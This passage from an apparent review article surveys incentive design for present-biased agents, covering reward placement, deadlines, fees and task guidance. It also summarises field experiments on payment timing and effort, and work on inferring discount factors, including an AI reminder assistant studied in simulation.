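These results assume that work can be cut at any point and that stopping and restarting takes no extra effort. If each restart took effort, there would be a best number of steps, since each extra one helps less than the last. Halpern and Saraf distinguish their suggested steps from checkpoints, where a teacher moves part of the final grade to an earlier deadline, and they leave checkpoints to future work. On a simple chain, the rule above implies that checkpoints are risky, because any part of the reward that the agent receives early no longer counts towards the tasks that remain.

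### How hard it is to place rewards well

On a single chain, a designer can find the smallest rewards that work by applying the rule to each task in turn. In a network with forks, the agent may also choose the wrong branch, and a reward meant to influence the choice at one state can change the choice at another.

Albers and Kraft studied the problem of deciding whether some placement of rewards will bring the agent to the goal within a budget. The rewards cannot be negative, and only those the agent collects count towards the budget. If β is strictly between 0 and 1, the problem is NP-complete, although a computer can quickly check any proposed placement by simulating the agent.

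The problem is easy at both extremes of β. With β = 0, later rewards don't affect the agent, so it reaches the goal only if each next task takes no effort. With β = 1, it takes the route with the least total effort and never changes its mind, so the designer can put a reward equal to that effort at the goal.

The problem is still NP-complete when the budget is zero, so the agent must do all the work for rewards it never collects. In Albers and Kraft's proof, each such reward has to be attractive from one state and no longer worth collecting from the next. The network also contains paths back to earlier rewards, so a badly chosen combination of rewards lets the agent collect one. Finding a combination that prevents this is as hard as picking a given number of sets from a list so that no two overlap, which is NP-complete.

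This also rules out fast approximations, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly. A method that guaranteed a cost of at most ten times the minimum, for example, would have to find a cost of zero whenever zero was possible.

Tang and colleagues had already studied three other versions of the problem. In the first, the designer's budget covers every reward on offer, whether or not the agent collects it. In the second, the designer may place rewards only on the path the agent takes. The third allows negative rewards and counts the absolute value of every reward toward the cost. All three are NP-hard for β below 1. Tang and colleagues suspected that the version in which the designer pays only for collected rewards was also hard, but could not prove it.

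Under any of Tang and colleagues' three rules, the smallest budget that gets the car washed is 3, because a promised reward for the room would use at least 9 of the budget or break the rules. Under Albers and Kraft's rule the smallest budget is 0, so exploiting the agent appears to use none of it. A designer who wants a program to find incentives without tricking anyone should therefore use one of the first two rules, although the computation is no easier.

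If the agent discounts exponentially, a designer who has chosen a policy can use a linear programme to find the smallest total reward that induces it. With a present-biased agent, it is hard to find even the smallest total reward that gets the agent to the end of the chain.

### Deadlines

A designer can also remove options. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 who must complete two projects during a three-week course, for a reward of 16. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. She does nothing in the first week. In the second, she counts the total effort as 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 if she does one project now and one later, and as 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 if she leaves both to the last week, so she waits. In the last week, finishing would take an effort of 9 for a reward she discounts to 8, so she drops the course.

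If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, the student does one in each of the last two weeks and passes, at a total cost of 9. The instructor could instead raise the final reward by 2. That would keep her going in the last week, but she would still leave both projects until then, at a total cost of 11. A bonus of just over 1 for having one project done by the end of week two would change her choice in that week, and she would then finish for the original final reward of 16. An early bonus failed in the two-task chain, but it works here because the student goes wrong before she would earn it.

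Albers and Kraft give an example in which a deadline works much better than rewards. Alice will get 1 euro for washing the car, whenever she does it. The car gets dirtier each day, so washing it on day i takes effort equivalent to i/50 euros, while waiting takes none. With β = 1/3, she always prefers to wash it tomorrow. On day 50, even tomorrow's wash seems to take more effort than the reward is worth (51/150 against 50/150, both discounted by β), and she gives up.

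With a deadline on day 16, she washes the car that day because the effort, 0.32, is just below the 0.33 that the euro is worth to her, but day 17 would be too late. An earlier deadline would also work and spare her some effort. Without a deadline, a larger reward doesn't make her start sooner, since she gets it whichever day she washes the car. If the offer stays open for 100 days, she will wait until the last day, and the family must pay 6 euros to make her do it then.

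The reward is weak here largely because the network is drawn so that every wash leads to the same goal, which prevents the family from paying more for an early one. If they could, just over 2 cents extra for washing the car on the first day would be enough. The extra money would act like a deadline because Alice would lose it by waiting.

Finding the right options to remove is another hard problem. Tang and colleagues and Albers and Kraft independently proved it NP-hard. One reason is that the agent may need a plan it will never carry out. In an example from Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, a student called Bob counts each day's work three times over and expects a reward of 59 for a five-day course. He can follow three plans:

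- The even plan costs 6 on the first day and 10 on each of the others. On the first day it looks like 18 + 40 = 58, so he starts. On the second day it looks like 60, which is too much.
- The lighter plan costs 6 on the second day, then 10, 16 and 10. On the second day it looks like 54, so he switches to it.
- A still lazier plan tempts him on the third day, but leaves 21 for the last day. That looks like 63, so he quits.

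The instructor has to remove the lazy plan and keep the other two. With only the lighter plan, Bob would never start, because on the first day its cost looks like 60 and the reward is 59. With the even plan also available, he starts out expecting to follow it, switches once to the lighter plan, and finishes at a real cost of 48. He is wrong about what he will do, but he still gains 11.

Fomin and Strømme show that a designer can quickly find the best single path to leave open, if one will work. If the designer may leave even one point where the agent has a choice, the problem is NP-complete, but their proof relies on costs of vastly different sizes. When the costs are whole numbers of moderate size and the number of choice points is small and fixed, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time.

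### Penalties

Instead of removing an option, the designer can charge a fee for it. A large enough fee has the same effect as a ban. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, assume that the fees go to a third party such as a charity, so the designer gains nothing from them.

A small fee sometimes works better than a ban. The agent counts a fee in full if it is due today, but counts only a fraction β of it if it is due tomorrow. The fee can therefore stop the agent from taking an exit now while leaving the exit attractive as a plan for later. A ban also removes that plan, which the agent may need to keep going. Albers and Kraft prove that using fees instead of bans can reduce the final reward the designer must offer by a factor of up to 1/β.

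In their example of the largest saving, the designer saves at the agent's expense. The agent can walk a long path of tiny tasks, or at any point take a shortcut with a single task of cost 3. With β = 1/3, a designer limited to bans must offer a reward of 9, and the agent can then reach the goal by the shortcut at a cost of 3. If the designer instead charges a small fee for entering the shortcut, the agent always prefers to walk one more step and take the shortcut next time. It walks the whole path without paying a fee, and a reward of just over 3 is enough to keep it going. But the tiny tasks add up to a cost of at least 18. The designer saves nearly 6, while the agent goes from a gain of 6 to a loss of almost 15.

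Albers and Kraft measure a scheme by the reward it requires, so this counts as a success. A designer who cares about the agent would have to add a limit on the agent's real costs.

Fees affect which route the agent takes, but they don't make it more willing to finish. In one example, a student can pass a course by giving one presentation, which takes 3 units of effort, or by doing homework every week, which takes 1 unit each time. She values passing at 6, but she discounts all future effort and rewards to a third of their value (β = 1/3). Each week she does the homework and plans to give the presentation the week after, so in a ten-week course she does 10 units of work for a reward of 6. A fee equivalent to just over 1 unit on the first week's homework would make the presentation the better option, but she would drop the course instead, because the presentation takes 3 units and she perceives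 the reward as only 2. The designer would also have to raise the reward to 9 so that she perceives it as 3.

Fees are easier to compute than bans. If the designer knows which path the agent should take, a simple method works backwards from the goal, setting a fee on each exit just high enough to make staying on the path look cheaper. The agent then never pays a fee, and the designer can bring the required reward as close as they like to the minimum that fees allow for that path. Choosing the best path is NP-hard, but Albers and Kraft found a fast method whose required reward is at most twice the minimum. For bans, the best guarantee they knew of was 1 + √n times the minimum in a network of n states, or 11 times for 100 states.

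### Guiding the agent through a chosen task

Sometimes the designer cares which tasks the agent does on the way to the goal. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, give the example of a PhD student with β = 1/3 who values her degree at 24, so it counts as 8 while it is still in the future. After a first project that costs 6, she can do three more that cost 2 each. Or she can do a small one that costs 1, followed by either a project that costs 6 and that her adviser especially wants, or two others that cost 3 and 7.

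The student starts out planning to do the three projects, because that route appears to cost 6 + 6/3 = 8. After the first project she switches to the small one and avoids the adviser's project, because 3 + 7/3 = 5.33 looks better than 6. If the adviser leaves only the route he wants, it appears to cost 8.33 at the start and she never begins. He should remove only the option with costs of 3 and then 7. She then starts because of a plan she will later drop, does his project, and gets her degree at a total cost of 13.

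Finding a small set of tasks to remove is hard even when only one task is required. Unlike placing rewards, it is just as hard for an agent without present bias (β = 1). Such an agent takes the route that takes the least effort, and the designer still has to find a few tasks whose removal makes that route include the required task. The problem becomes manageable if the designer needs few changes and every route is short.

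The designer can also add tasks. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that combines adding and removing tasks. An engineer with β = 1/2 values a future reward of 36 at only 18. His team leader wants him to run a thorough evaluation, but every route that includes it has a perceived cost of at least 20. She removes a shortcut that skips the evaluation and adds a low-cost link to the evaluation from another route. The engineer starts on that other route, which has a perceived cost of 18. After one task, the link and the evaluation have a perceived cost of 11, compared with 12 for his original plan, so he switches. He finishes at a real cost of 31, which is 5 more than he had planned but less than the reward.

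The general problem is NP-hard even in networks that are almost as simple as trees. Belova and colleagues give a method that is efficient when the network is close to a tree and its routes have only a few different total costs.

Another approach is to study simpler projects that can be solved with a formula. Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima (2024), in *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias*, give a formula for the agent's whole course of action and use it to find the best goals and reward schedules. Akagi, Kim and Kurashima (2025), in *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents*, derive the best interventions for exponential and hyperbolic discounting.

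Much of this work follows Kleinberg and Oren in assuming that present bias is the agent's only form of discounting. Akagi and Kurashima, in *Delta Matters*, drop that assumption and find that ordinary discounting strongly affects which intervention is best. In the two-task chain, for example, if the agent also discounts at γ = 0.9 per step, the final reward must be 4/(0.5 × 0.9) = 8.9 instead of 8 when it comes one step after the agent begins the second task, and 23 when it comes ten steps after. With present bias alone, 8 would be enough at either date.

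## Experiments on early and late payment

The models so far use a known discount factor to determine where a reward must be placed. Experiments with people often keep the reward fixed, vary when people receive it, and measure how hard they work. Delay made a large difference in some experiments and hardly any in others, partly because people can be impatient about effort without being impatient about money.

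### The same reward at two dates

In *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, Levitt, List and colleagues (2016) report experiments with over 5,700 pupils in and around Chicago. The pupils took computer tests that had little bearing on their own futures. Just before a test began, the administrator offered some groups $10, $20 or a trophy that cost about $3 for beating their previous score. The pupils had no time to study, so the reward could only change how hard they tried. Some groups received the reward before the test and had to hand it back if they didn't improve.

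Across all rounds of the experiment, an immediate $20 reward raised scores by 0.07 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03, so the true effect is probably between 0.01 and 0.13. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations when pupils held the money during the test. An immediate $10 reward had no clear effect overall.

In one round, some groups would get their reward a month after the test. The table compares them with groups in the same round that got theirs immediately. Effects are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

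| Reward | Paid at once | Paid a month later | Pupils in the delayed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.08 (0.05) | −0.05 (0.10) | 133 |
| Trophy | 0.04 (0.09) | 0.04 (0.05) | 168 |
| $20, held during the test | 0.21 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.15) | 44 |
| Trophy, held during the test | 0.30 (0.08) | 0.00 (0.10) | 117 |

Overall, the delayed rewards did significantly worse than the immediate ones (p < 0.01), and Levitt and colleagues conclude that delay removed all of the rewards' motivating power. The results for individual rewards are less clear. Two of the four worked about as well delayed as immediate, but one of these had little effect either way and the other had only 44 pupils in its delayed group. The researchers also assigned whole year groups to each reward, so the results are less precise than if they had assigned pupils individually. In the final and largest round, even immediate rewards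 had almost no effect, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for this.

The weak result for an immediate $10 helps to interpret the result for the delayed $20. If $10 paid at once is too little to make pupils try harder, so is $20 paid a month later, provided the delay at least halves its value to them. With a discount factor of 0.5 per month, the price rule implies that a delayed $40 would work as well as an immediate $20. But the researchers didn't offer larger delayed rewards, so we don't know how much larger a reward must be to make up for a month's delay.

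Delay had much less effect on the online workers in DellaVigna and Pope (2017), *What Motivates Effort?* They paid people $1 to press two keys in alternation for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. There were 9,861 participants in 18 groups of about 550. Three of the groups earned a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, which arrived within 24 hours, after two weeks or after four weeks:

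| Bonus per 100 points | When it arrived | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,521 | 31 |
| 1 cent | Within 24 hours | 2,029 | 27 |
| 1 cent | After two weeks | 2,004 | 27 |
| 1 cent | After four weeks | 1,970 | 29 |

The bonus raised the average score by 508 points, and delaying payment by four weeks reduced that gain by only 59. The 59-point reduction has a standard error of about 40, so it could be due to chance.

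The workers may still have been impatient, because their effort barely depended on the size of the bonus either. A group that earned a tenth as much, 1 cent per 1,000 points, still averaged 1,883 points. So a delay that reduced the bonus's value by nine-tenths would have lowered the score by only about 146 points. DellaVigna and Pope's main estimates are a present bias β of 1.17 and a weekly discount factor of 0.75, which would make the four-week bonus worth 37 per cent of its face value. But the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.09 to 11 for β and from 0.33 to 1.5 for the discount factor, so the data are compatible with both severe present bias and none.

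Before seeing these results, 208 academic experts forecast them. They expected most of the drop in scores to come with the first two weeks of delay, as present bias predicts, and their median forecast implied a β of 0.76. Scores actually fell by 25 points with the first two weeks of delay and by another 34 with the next two.

The two experiments are consistent if the timing of a reward matters only where its size does. The pupils seem to have needed more than $10 to try harder, so discounting a $20 reward could undo its effect, whereas almost any bonus made the online workers press faster.

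### Effort as payday approaches

In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) measured discounting over days instead of weeks. They ran a data-entry office in Mysore, India, for 13 months. Their main results cover 102 full-time workers over eight months. The workers earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered correctly, plus a small fee for turning up. Everyone collected their pay weekly, but the researchers randomly assigned each worker a payday of Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday so they could separate the effect of payday from that of the weekend.

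Average output was 5,337 fields a day, counting absences as zero. It rose as payday came nearer:

| Days until payday | Extra fields, compared with six or more days before | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 176 | 119 |
| 4 | 332 | 123 |
| 3 | 374 | 112 |
| 2 | 417 | 113 |
| 1 | 539 | 95 |
| 0 | 428 | 94 |

The small drop on payday probably happened because workers had to stop at least 20 minutes early to collect their money. Much of the overall rise came from attendance, which was 7.7 percentage points higher on payday than at the start of the cycle.

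Kaur and colleagues also worked out what this rise is worth in pay. In their model, a worker chooses effort by weighing its cost today against the discounted piece rate. To get tomorrow's effort today, the employer has to multiply the piece rate by

(weight of the wage tomorrow) / (weight of the wage today).

For an exponential discounter this ratio is 1/γ, the price rule for one step of delay. To measure how pay affects output, the researchers later raised the piece rate by a third on randomly chosen days, and output rose by 11 per cent. The 8 per cent rise over the pay cycle is therefore about what a 24 per cent pay increase would produce.

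Spread over six days, this comes to a discount of 4 per cent a day, or a daily γ of about 0.96. An exponential discounter with this γ would give a payment a year away less than a millionth of its full weight. Kaur and colleagues compare the daily rate with standard estimates of about 5 per cent a year. They make several simplifying assumptions, including that output always responds to pay in the same proportion, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Discounting that is steep over days and much shallower over years fits these estimates better than exponential discounting does.

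Output also rose by 8 per cent in the week before major festivals, when people spend heavily. Workers knew the dates well in advance, so those who kept to a long-term plan would have spread the extra work over earlier weeks.

Output rose gradually over the pay week, which doesn't fit the quasi-hyperbolic model. If workers put an extra penalty on all delayed rewards but otherwise discount little, output should stay flat until payday and then jump. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the rise gets steeper near payday, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

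### Workers who penalised themselves

On some days, the same workers could set themselves a target. A worker who reached it earned the usual rate, but one who fell short earned half that rate for every field entered that day. Someone with a target of 5,000 fields would earn 150 rupees for reaching it and 73.50 for stopping at 4,900. Without a target, stopping at 4,900 would earn 147. The target would make the last 100 fields worth 76.50 rupees instead of 3.

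A target can never increase a worker's pay for a given output, so an exponential discounter has no reason to set one. A worker who expects to slack off later in the day might want one, for the same reason that the sophisticated agent at the fork would pay for a binding choice.

Workers set a target 36 per cent of the time when they had the option. Having the option raised average output by 2 per cent, which implies a rise of about 6 per cent when workers used it. Kaur and colleagues estimate that it would take an 18 per cent pay rise to raise output that much. In their model, this means that these workers gave the rewards of effort, relative to the effort itself, at least 18 per cent more weight before starting work than while working. In quasi-hyperbolic terms, their β is at most 1/1.18, or about 0.85.

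Workers whose output rose more than average before payday were 49 per cent more likely to choose a target, and having the option raised their output by 9 per cent. The link between the payday effect and choosing a target strengthened with experience, which suggests that workers learned whether targets helped them. This link is also hard to explain if workers chose targets by mistake or to please their employer.

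Workers chose targets about equally often the evening before work and on the morning itself. This contradicted the prediction that a hyperbolic discounter would be keener on a target the evening before, when the work is further away. Kaur and colleagues suggest that in the evening, workers didn't yet know whether a slow network or a late bus would make them miss the target. When such uncertainty was low, workers did choose targets more often in the evening, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the result.

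The quasi-hyperbolic model explains this finding, because in both cases the work is still in the future and β applies equally. So the simplest version of each model explains one of the two patterns but not the other.

### How large is present bias?

A common way to measure present bias is the convex time budget, in which participants divide a sum of money, or an amount of work, between an earlier and a later date at various exchange rates. Participants are present-biased if they allocate more money, or less work, to the earlier date when it is today than when it is weeks away. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied substantially between studies. They also found modest evidence that researchers were more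 likely to report results showing present bias, so the published average is probably somewhat exaggerated.

Whether participants were dividing money or something else accounted for most of the variation that Imai and colleagues could explain, though this difference shrank once they corrected for selective reporting. Kaur and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which students were present-biased about work but not about cash. The evidence from the data-entry workers was similar. At the end of the experiment, they chose between options such as 20 rupees today and 24 in three days, and their choices poorly predicted who worked harder before payday or wanted targets.

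A measure of β taken from choices about money may therefore be a poor guide to how someone will treat an unpleasant task. β also varies between people. Kaur and colleagues estimate that, for data-entry workers with above-average payday effects who used targets, the targets had as much effect as an 85 per cent pay rise would have had. By the same reasoning as before, β for these workers is no more than 0.54, compared with 0.85 for target users as a whole.

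### Paying for several days together

The models in earlier sections apply the same discount to the agent's effort and its pay. *Designing Incentives for Impatient People* (Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2024) treats the two separately. An earlier version, *Incentivizing Behavioral Change*, predicts that frequent payment should work better for people who are impatient about payment. It also predicts that tying payments together, so that today's effort raises what people can earn from later effort, should work better for those who are impatient about effort.

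The second prediction is less obvious, and a two-day example shows how it works. Suppose walking costs the agent 10 units of effort each day. The designer can pay for each day separately, on the day, or make one payment at the end of the second day on condition that the agent walked on both. Let the agent discount effort, money or both by half for each day of delay:

| What the agent discounts | Total if paid day by day | Single payment for both days |
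|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Effort only | 20 | 15 |
| Money only | 20 | 40 |
| Effort and money | 20 | 30 |

Day-by-day payment always costs 20, because each day the agent compares 10 of effort now with 10 of money now. Under the single payment, an agent who discounts only effort counts the total effort as 10 + 5 = 15 on the first day, so 15 is enough to get it started. On the second day the walk takes the full 10 of effort, but the agent walks again because doing so earns the whole 15. The single payment can be smaller because the agent starts when it counts the second day's effort as only 5.

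If the agent also discounts money, it values the payment at half its amount on the first day, so the designer has to offer 30. The rule for chains of tasks gives the same amount with β = 1/2: 10/0.5 + 10 = 30. So the advice to pay impatient people sooner is right if they are impatient about money, but can be wrong if they are impatient only about effort.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested both predictions in India, in a trial with about 3,200 people who had diabetes or were at risk of it. According to *Stepping Up to Combat Urban Diabetes*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the basic incentive paid 20 rupees (about $0.33) for each day a person walked at least 10,000 steps. This raised the share of days on which people met the target by 20 percentage points, or 67 per cent. On average, people walked 1,266 more steps a day, equivalent to about 13 minutes of brisk walking.

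Some participants were paid daily, some weekly and some monthly, and J-PAL reports that all three schedules were equally effective. Others had a bundled contract, which, according to *Incentivizing Behavioral Change*, paid for a day's walking only if the person also met the target on a minimum number of other days. On average, this contract produced as much walking as the basic one and cost 15 per cent less. Both a direct measure of participants' impatience and a model fitted to the data suggested that the bundled contract worked better for impatient people.

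The two-day example leaves out a drawback of bundling. A person who misses too many days through illness can no longer qualify, so the contract gives them no reason to walk for the rest of the period, and they get nothing for the days they did walk. A designer can reduce this problem by requiring fewer days or using shorter periods, but either change reduces the saving.

The designer may also gain at the agent's expense, as Alice's family did with the car. In the two-day example, the agent does 20 units of work for a payment of 15. The walkers, however, also benefited from the exercise. J-PAL reports that the incentives improved health by 0.05 standard deviations, which is a small benefit, but Alice received nothing equivalent.

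### Money that can wait

The walkers' indifference to the payment schedule is hard to reconcile with the pay cycle in Mysore. Walkers paid monthly waited about two weeks on average for each day's reward. At a discount of 4 per cent a day, the reward would lose over 40 per cent of its value in that time, so monthly payment should have produced noticeably less walking than daily payment, unless walking hardly responded to the amount. One possible reason for the difference is that the data-entry workers were earning their full-time wages, while the walkers were earning a small extra. A person short of cash until payday has a practical reason to value wages more as payday approaches, even if they are not generally impatient about money.

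Some people prefer to be paid later. Several data-entry workers asked the managers to hold back their earnings for weeks at a time to help them save for large purchases. The experiment's nine managerial staff chose monthly salaries over weekly ones. For such people, more frequent pay could bring forward the reward for effort but make it harder to save.

### Distrust and inconvenience

Doubt about whether the money would arrive could also explain why delay made the rewards less effective in the schools. Levitt and colleagues suggest that handing over the reward before the test may have worked well partly because it convinced pupils that these unusual payments were real.

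If distrust were the main problem, letting pupils hold a delayed reward during the test should have helped. The results in the first table are mixed. The $20 that pupils had held kept its effect when they had to wait a month to get it back, but the trophy lost all of its effect. The two groups had 44 and 117 pupils, too few for either result to be conclusive. The delayed groups also had to wait a month for their scores, so some pupils may have been put off by the late feedback rather than the late money. But telling unrewarded pupils that their scores would come late made no significant difference.

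Distrust is a weaker explanation for the pay cycle in Mysore, because workers there collected their wages from the same office every week. Delay made little difference to the online workers. They received their bonuses through the same account whatever the date, so a later bonus was no harder to collect.

Researchers who study choices about money have tried to make early and late payments equally easy to collect. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, in *How Soon is Now?*, note that present bias over money then often appears small or absent. They suggest this may be because making the payments equally convenient often meant slightly delaying the early one. If present bias applies only to immediate payments, an experiment that compares two future payments can't detect it. DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge the same weakness in their own design, since even their fastest bonus could take 24 hours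 to arrive.

If people doubt that a later payment will arrive, a designer can reassure them without paying at once, for example by putting the money in escrow or building a record of prompt payment. These measures don't help when people care less about next month. Knowing whether the problem is distrust or discounting therefore helps a designer decide whether to pay earlier.

### Which predictions hold up

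The experiments in the schools and the data-entry office support the prediction that a late reward motivates less than an early one of the same size. The online workers' scores moved in the predicted direction, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the walkers showed no effect. The prediction holds best where people respond strongly to the amount and need the money soon.

The idea that present-biased people will accept a penalty to control their later behaviour also has good support, though only from one workplace. The timing of their choices does not clearly support the further claim that they accept the penalty more readily when they choose earlier.

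The results fit worst with the assumption that an agent discounts everything at the same rate. The walkers behaved as if they discounted effort but not payment. A designer who used one rate for both would have paid them daily, at no benefit, and missed the cheaper contract. The success of bundling also qualifies the earlier result that a single bonus for many dates is expensive when the agent is impatient. That result holds for an agent who discounts the bonus, but an impatient agent who discounts only the work can cost less to motivate with a joint payment than a patient agent would.

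No one has yet tested the price rule's prediction about how fast the required reward grows with delay. The closest measurement comes from Mysore, where a 24 per cent pay rise would offset a wait of about six days. To test the prediction over longer delays, researchers would have to keep raising a late reward until it worked as well as an early one, then repeat this for several payment dates.

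## When the agent's discounting has to be inferred

A designer rarely knows an agent's discount factor, and a wrong estimate can put the reward in the wrong place. Suppose the designer in the running example believes γ is 0.7 and adds 4 to the 10 that comes two steps later. By that estimate, the alternative is worth 14 × 0.49 = 6.86 to the agent, more than the default's 6. If γ is really 0.6, the alternative is worth 14 × 0.36 = 5.04, so the agent still takes the default.

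The same 4 paid immediately would change the choice of both agents, and of any agent with γ above 0.45. It would work only for γ above 0.65 if paid two steps later. Whether an immediate reward works depends less on the estimate of γ, because the agent discounts only the original 10. A designer who knows nothing about γ can offer just over 6 immediately, which is enough at any γ.

### What a known policy reveals

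If the designer knows the rewards, the agent's choices put bounds on its discount factor γ. An agent that takes the default has γ below 0.77. If it switches when the designer adds a reward of 4 that arrives two steps later, its γ is also above 0.65.

In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi turn this reasoning into an algorithm for any finite MDP. The designer supplies the rewards, the transition probabilities and the agent's complete policy, and the algorithm finds every γ for which that policy is optimal.

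Checking the agent's policy against every other one would take too long, since ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies. The algorithm avoids this by using Smallwood's 1966 theorem that wherever the optimal policy changes as γ rises, the policies on either side differ in only one state. It therefore only needs to compare the agent's policy with the 20 that differ from it in one state. For each of these, it solves a polynomial equation (10γ² = 6 in the running example) for the γ at which the two policies are equally good. It then tests a value of γ between each pair of neighbouring solutions to see where the agent's policy is optimal.

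An agent's choice can be consistent with several separate ranges of γ. At the earlier fork between 10 at once and a gain of 50 followed by a loss of 50, an agent that takes the 10 has γ either below about 0.28 or above about 0.72. The second branch is worth 8 at both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, so adding just over 2 at once to that branch would change either agent's choice. But if the added reward comes two steps later, it must be more than 50 for the agent with γ = 0.2 and only a little over 3 for the agent with γ = 0.8.

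A single policy usually fits a wide range of values for the discount factor γ, so Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents whose environment changed repeatedly. The agents had γ = 0.9 throughout, and the algorithm kept only the values that fitted every policy they adopted. After 20 environments, both ends of the remaining range rounded to 0.90 in the problems with 10 and 100 states. The range was 0.87 to 0.90 with 20 states and 0.87 to 0.91 with 50.

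These simulated agents never made mistakes, and the algorithm had access to their choices in every state. The researchers also extend the method to agents whose policies are only close to optimal, but the ranges of γ are then wider. In the running example, an agent that takes the alternative must have γ above 0.77 if it always chooses the best option. If it sometimes settles for 90 per cent of the best value, γ could be as low as 0.73.

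### When the rewards are unknown too

An agent may take the default because it is impatient or because it doesn't much want the 10. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually on the assumption that the agent discounts exponentially. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study what can be inferred from behaviour when this assumption is false.

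They consider naive agents, sophisticated agents and agents they call resolute. A resolute agent keeps to the plan it made at the start, as Moghimi and colleagues' learner does. With exponential discounting, all three kinds act alike.

Skalse and Abate assume that agents choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The frequencies then reveal how much better the agent considers one action than another in the same state. For naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that behaviour reveals nothing further about the rewards. Let Q(s,a) be the agent's value for action a in state s. Two sets of rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when

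Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − Φ(s),

where Φ(s) can be any number for each state. This is a generalised form of potential-based shaping.

The remaining ambiguity matters when predicting what a more patient agent would do with the same rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then whatever the true rewards are, some other rewards would lead to the same behaviour as the true ones under the first function but different behaviour under the second. This holds in any environment of limited length where the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state. If the two functions differ only at longer delays, the problem still arises in some environments.

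In the running example, an agent with γ = 0.5 acts the same whether the alternative pays 10 two steps later or 2.5 at once. At γ = 0.9, the delayed payment is worth 8.1 and the immediate one is still worth 2.5, so the agent would leave the default only for the delayed payment. Watching the impatient agent therefore doesn't reveal what it would choose if it were patient. This is a serious problem for an assistant meant to help short-sighted people get what they want in the long run.

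The gap matters less to a designer who only wants to change this agent's choice and knows its γ. The default leads by 3.5 in both versions, so both require the same reward at any given date. But if γ is also unknown, the agent could have γ = 0.9 and value the later reward at 3.1. The lead is still 3.5, but a reward two steps later has to exceed 4.3 instead of 14.

The designer can measure the agent's discounting by experiment. By the price rule, the agent's weight for a two-step delay is the smallest immediate reward that changes its choice, divided by the smallest reward that does so two steps later. The designer doesn't need to know the original rewards. Identifying the shape of the discount curve takes a third date, because different curves can give the same weight at one delay. For example, an exponential agent with γ = 0.5 and a hyperbolic one with k = 1 give the same weight to a reward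 one step away and differ only at longer delays. The method works only if the agent values the added rewards in proportion to their size and doesn't refuse offers in the hope of better ones.

### An assistant for a short-sighted person

A rough model of someone's discounting may be good enough if its errors are mostly harmless. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) consider an AI assistant that tries to make a person more patient. For example, an app might remind someone that physical therapy will let them return to a favourite sport. The reminder lowers the person's k for one step. The person is heading either for a goal, such as finishing the therapy, or for a closer but less valuable distraction, such as watching television.

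The person discounts hyperbolically, which makes planning slow for the assistant. Moore and colleagues therefore replace the hyperbolic curve with exponential discounting at

γ = 1/(1+k).

An assistant can model a hyperbolic discounter as an exponential one, using the weight the person gives to a reward one step away as the discount factor. A hyperbolic discounter's weights fall by the largest proportion at the first step, and the exponential model repeats that fall at every step. The model therefore never overstates how much the person cares about the goal relative to the closer distraction, and it correctly predicts every case in which the person would choose the distraction. If the assistant also assumes that a reminder makes the person fully patient, it never misses a necessary reminder. The proof assumes that the assistant knows the environment, that nothing happens by chance and that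 the steps along the way take no effort.

The drawback is that the assistant sends some unnecessary reminders. When k = 1, the factor is 0.5. If the person is offered 6 now or 20 two steps later, they value the 20 at 6.67 and would wait, but its value in the model is 5, so the assistant sends a reminder. This happens whenever the later reward is between 18 and 24. A common alternative is γ = e^(−k), which comes from the average hazard rate in Sozou's derivation. It also ensures that the assistant misses no necessary reminder, but it makes the person seem even less patient. At k = 1 it equals 0.37, and the assistant sends unnecessary reminders for later rewards between 18 and 44.

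Moore and colleagues then simulated an assistant that had to learn how the person's actions led from one state to another. They generated 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states and ran each one five times, for 100 episodes per run. The goal was worth 1 to the person and the distraction between 0.1 and 0.5, and each step carried a small penalty. The simulated people had values of k from 0.1 to 5. The assistant gained 1 when the person reached the goal, lost 1 when they reached the distraction, and lost a small amount for each reminder.

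The assistant that used 1/(1+k) did better than one that modelled the person as hyperbolic with the correct k. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately but led the assistant to miss more necessary reminders. When the researchers gave the hyperbolic assistant the true environment, it did as well as one with full information, so its problems came from errors in its learned model of the environment. Approximating the hyperbolic curve more precisely hardly helped and took far more computing time.

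An assistant that always sent a reminder had an unnecessary-reminder rate of 0.8. The rate was 0.075 for an assistant using e^(−k) and lower for one using 1/(1+k). The advantage of 1/(1+k) was largest for very impatient people, but e^(−k) did better for fairly patient ones. An assistant that tried to learn γ from the person's behaviour did worse than the one with the fixed factor when the goal was close, but the difference shrank when the goal was further away.

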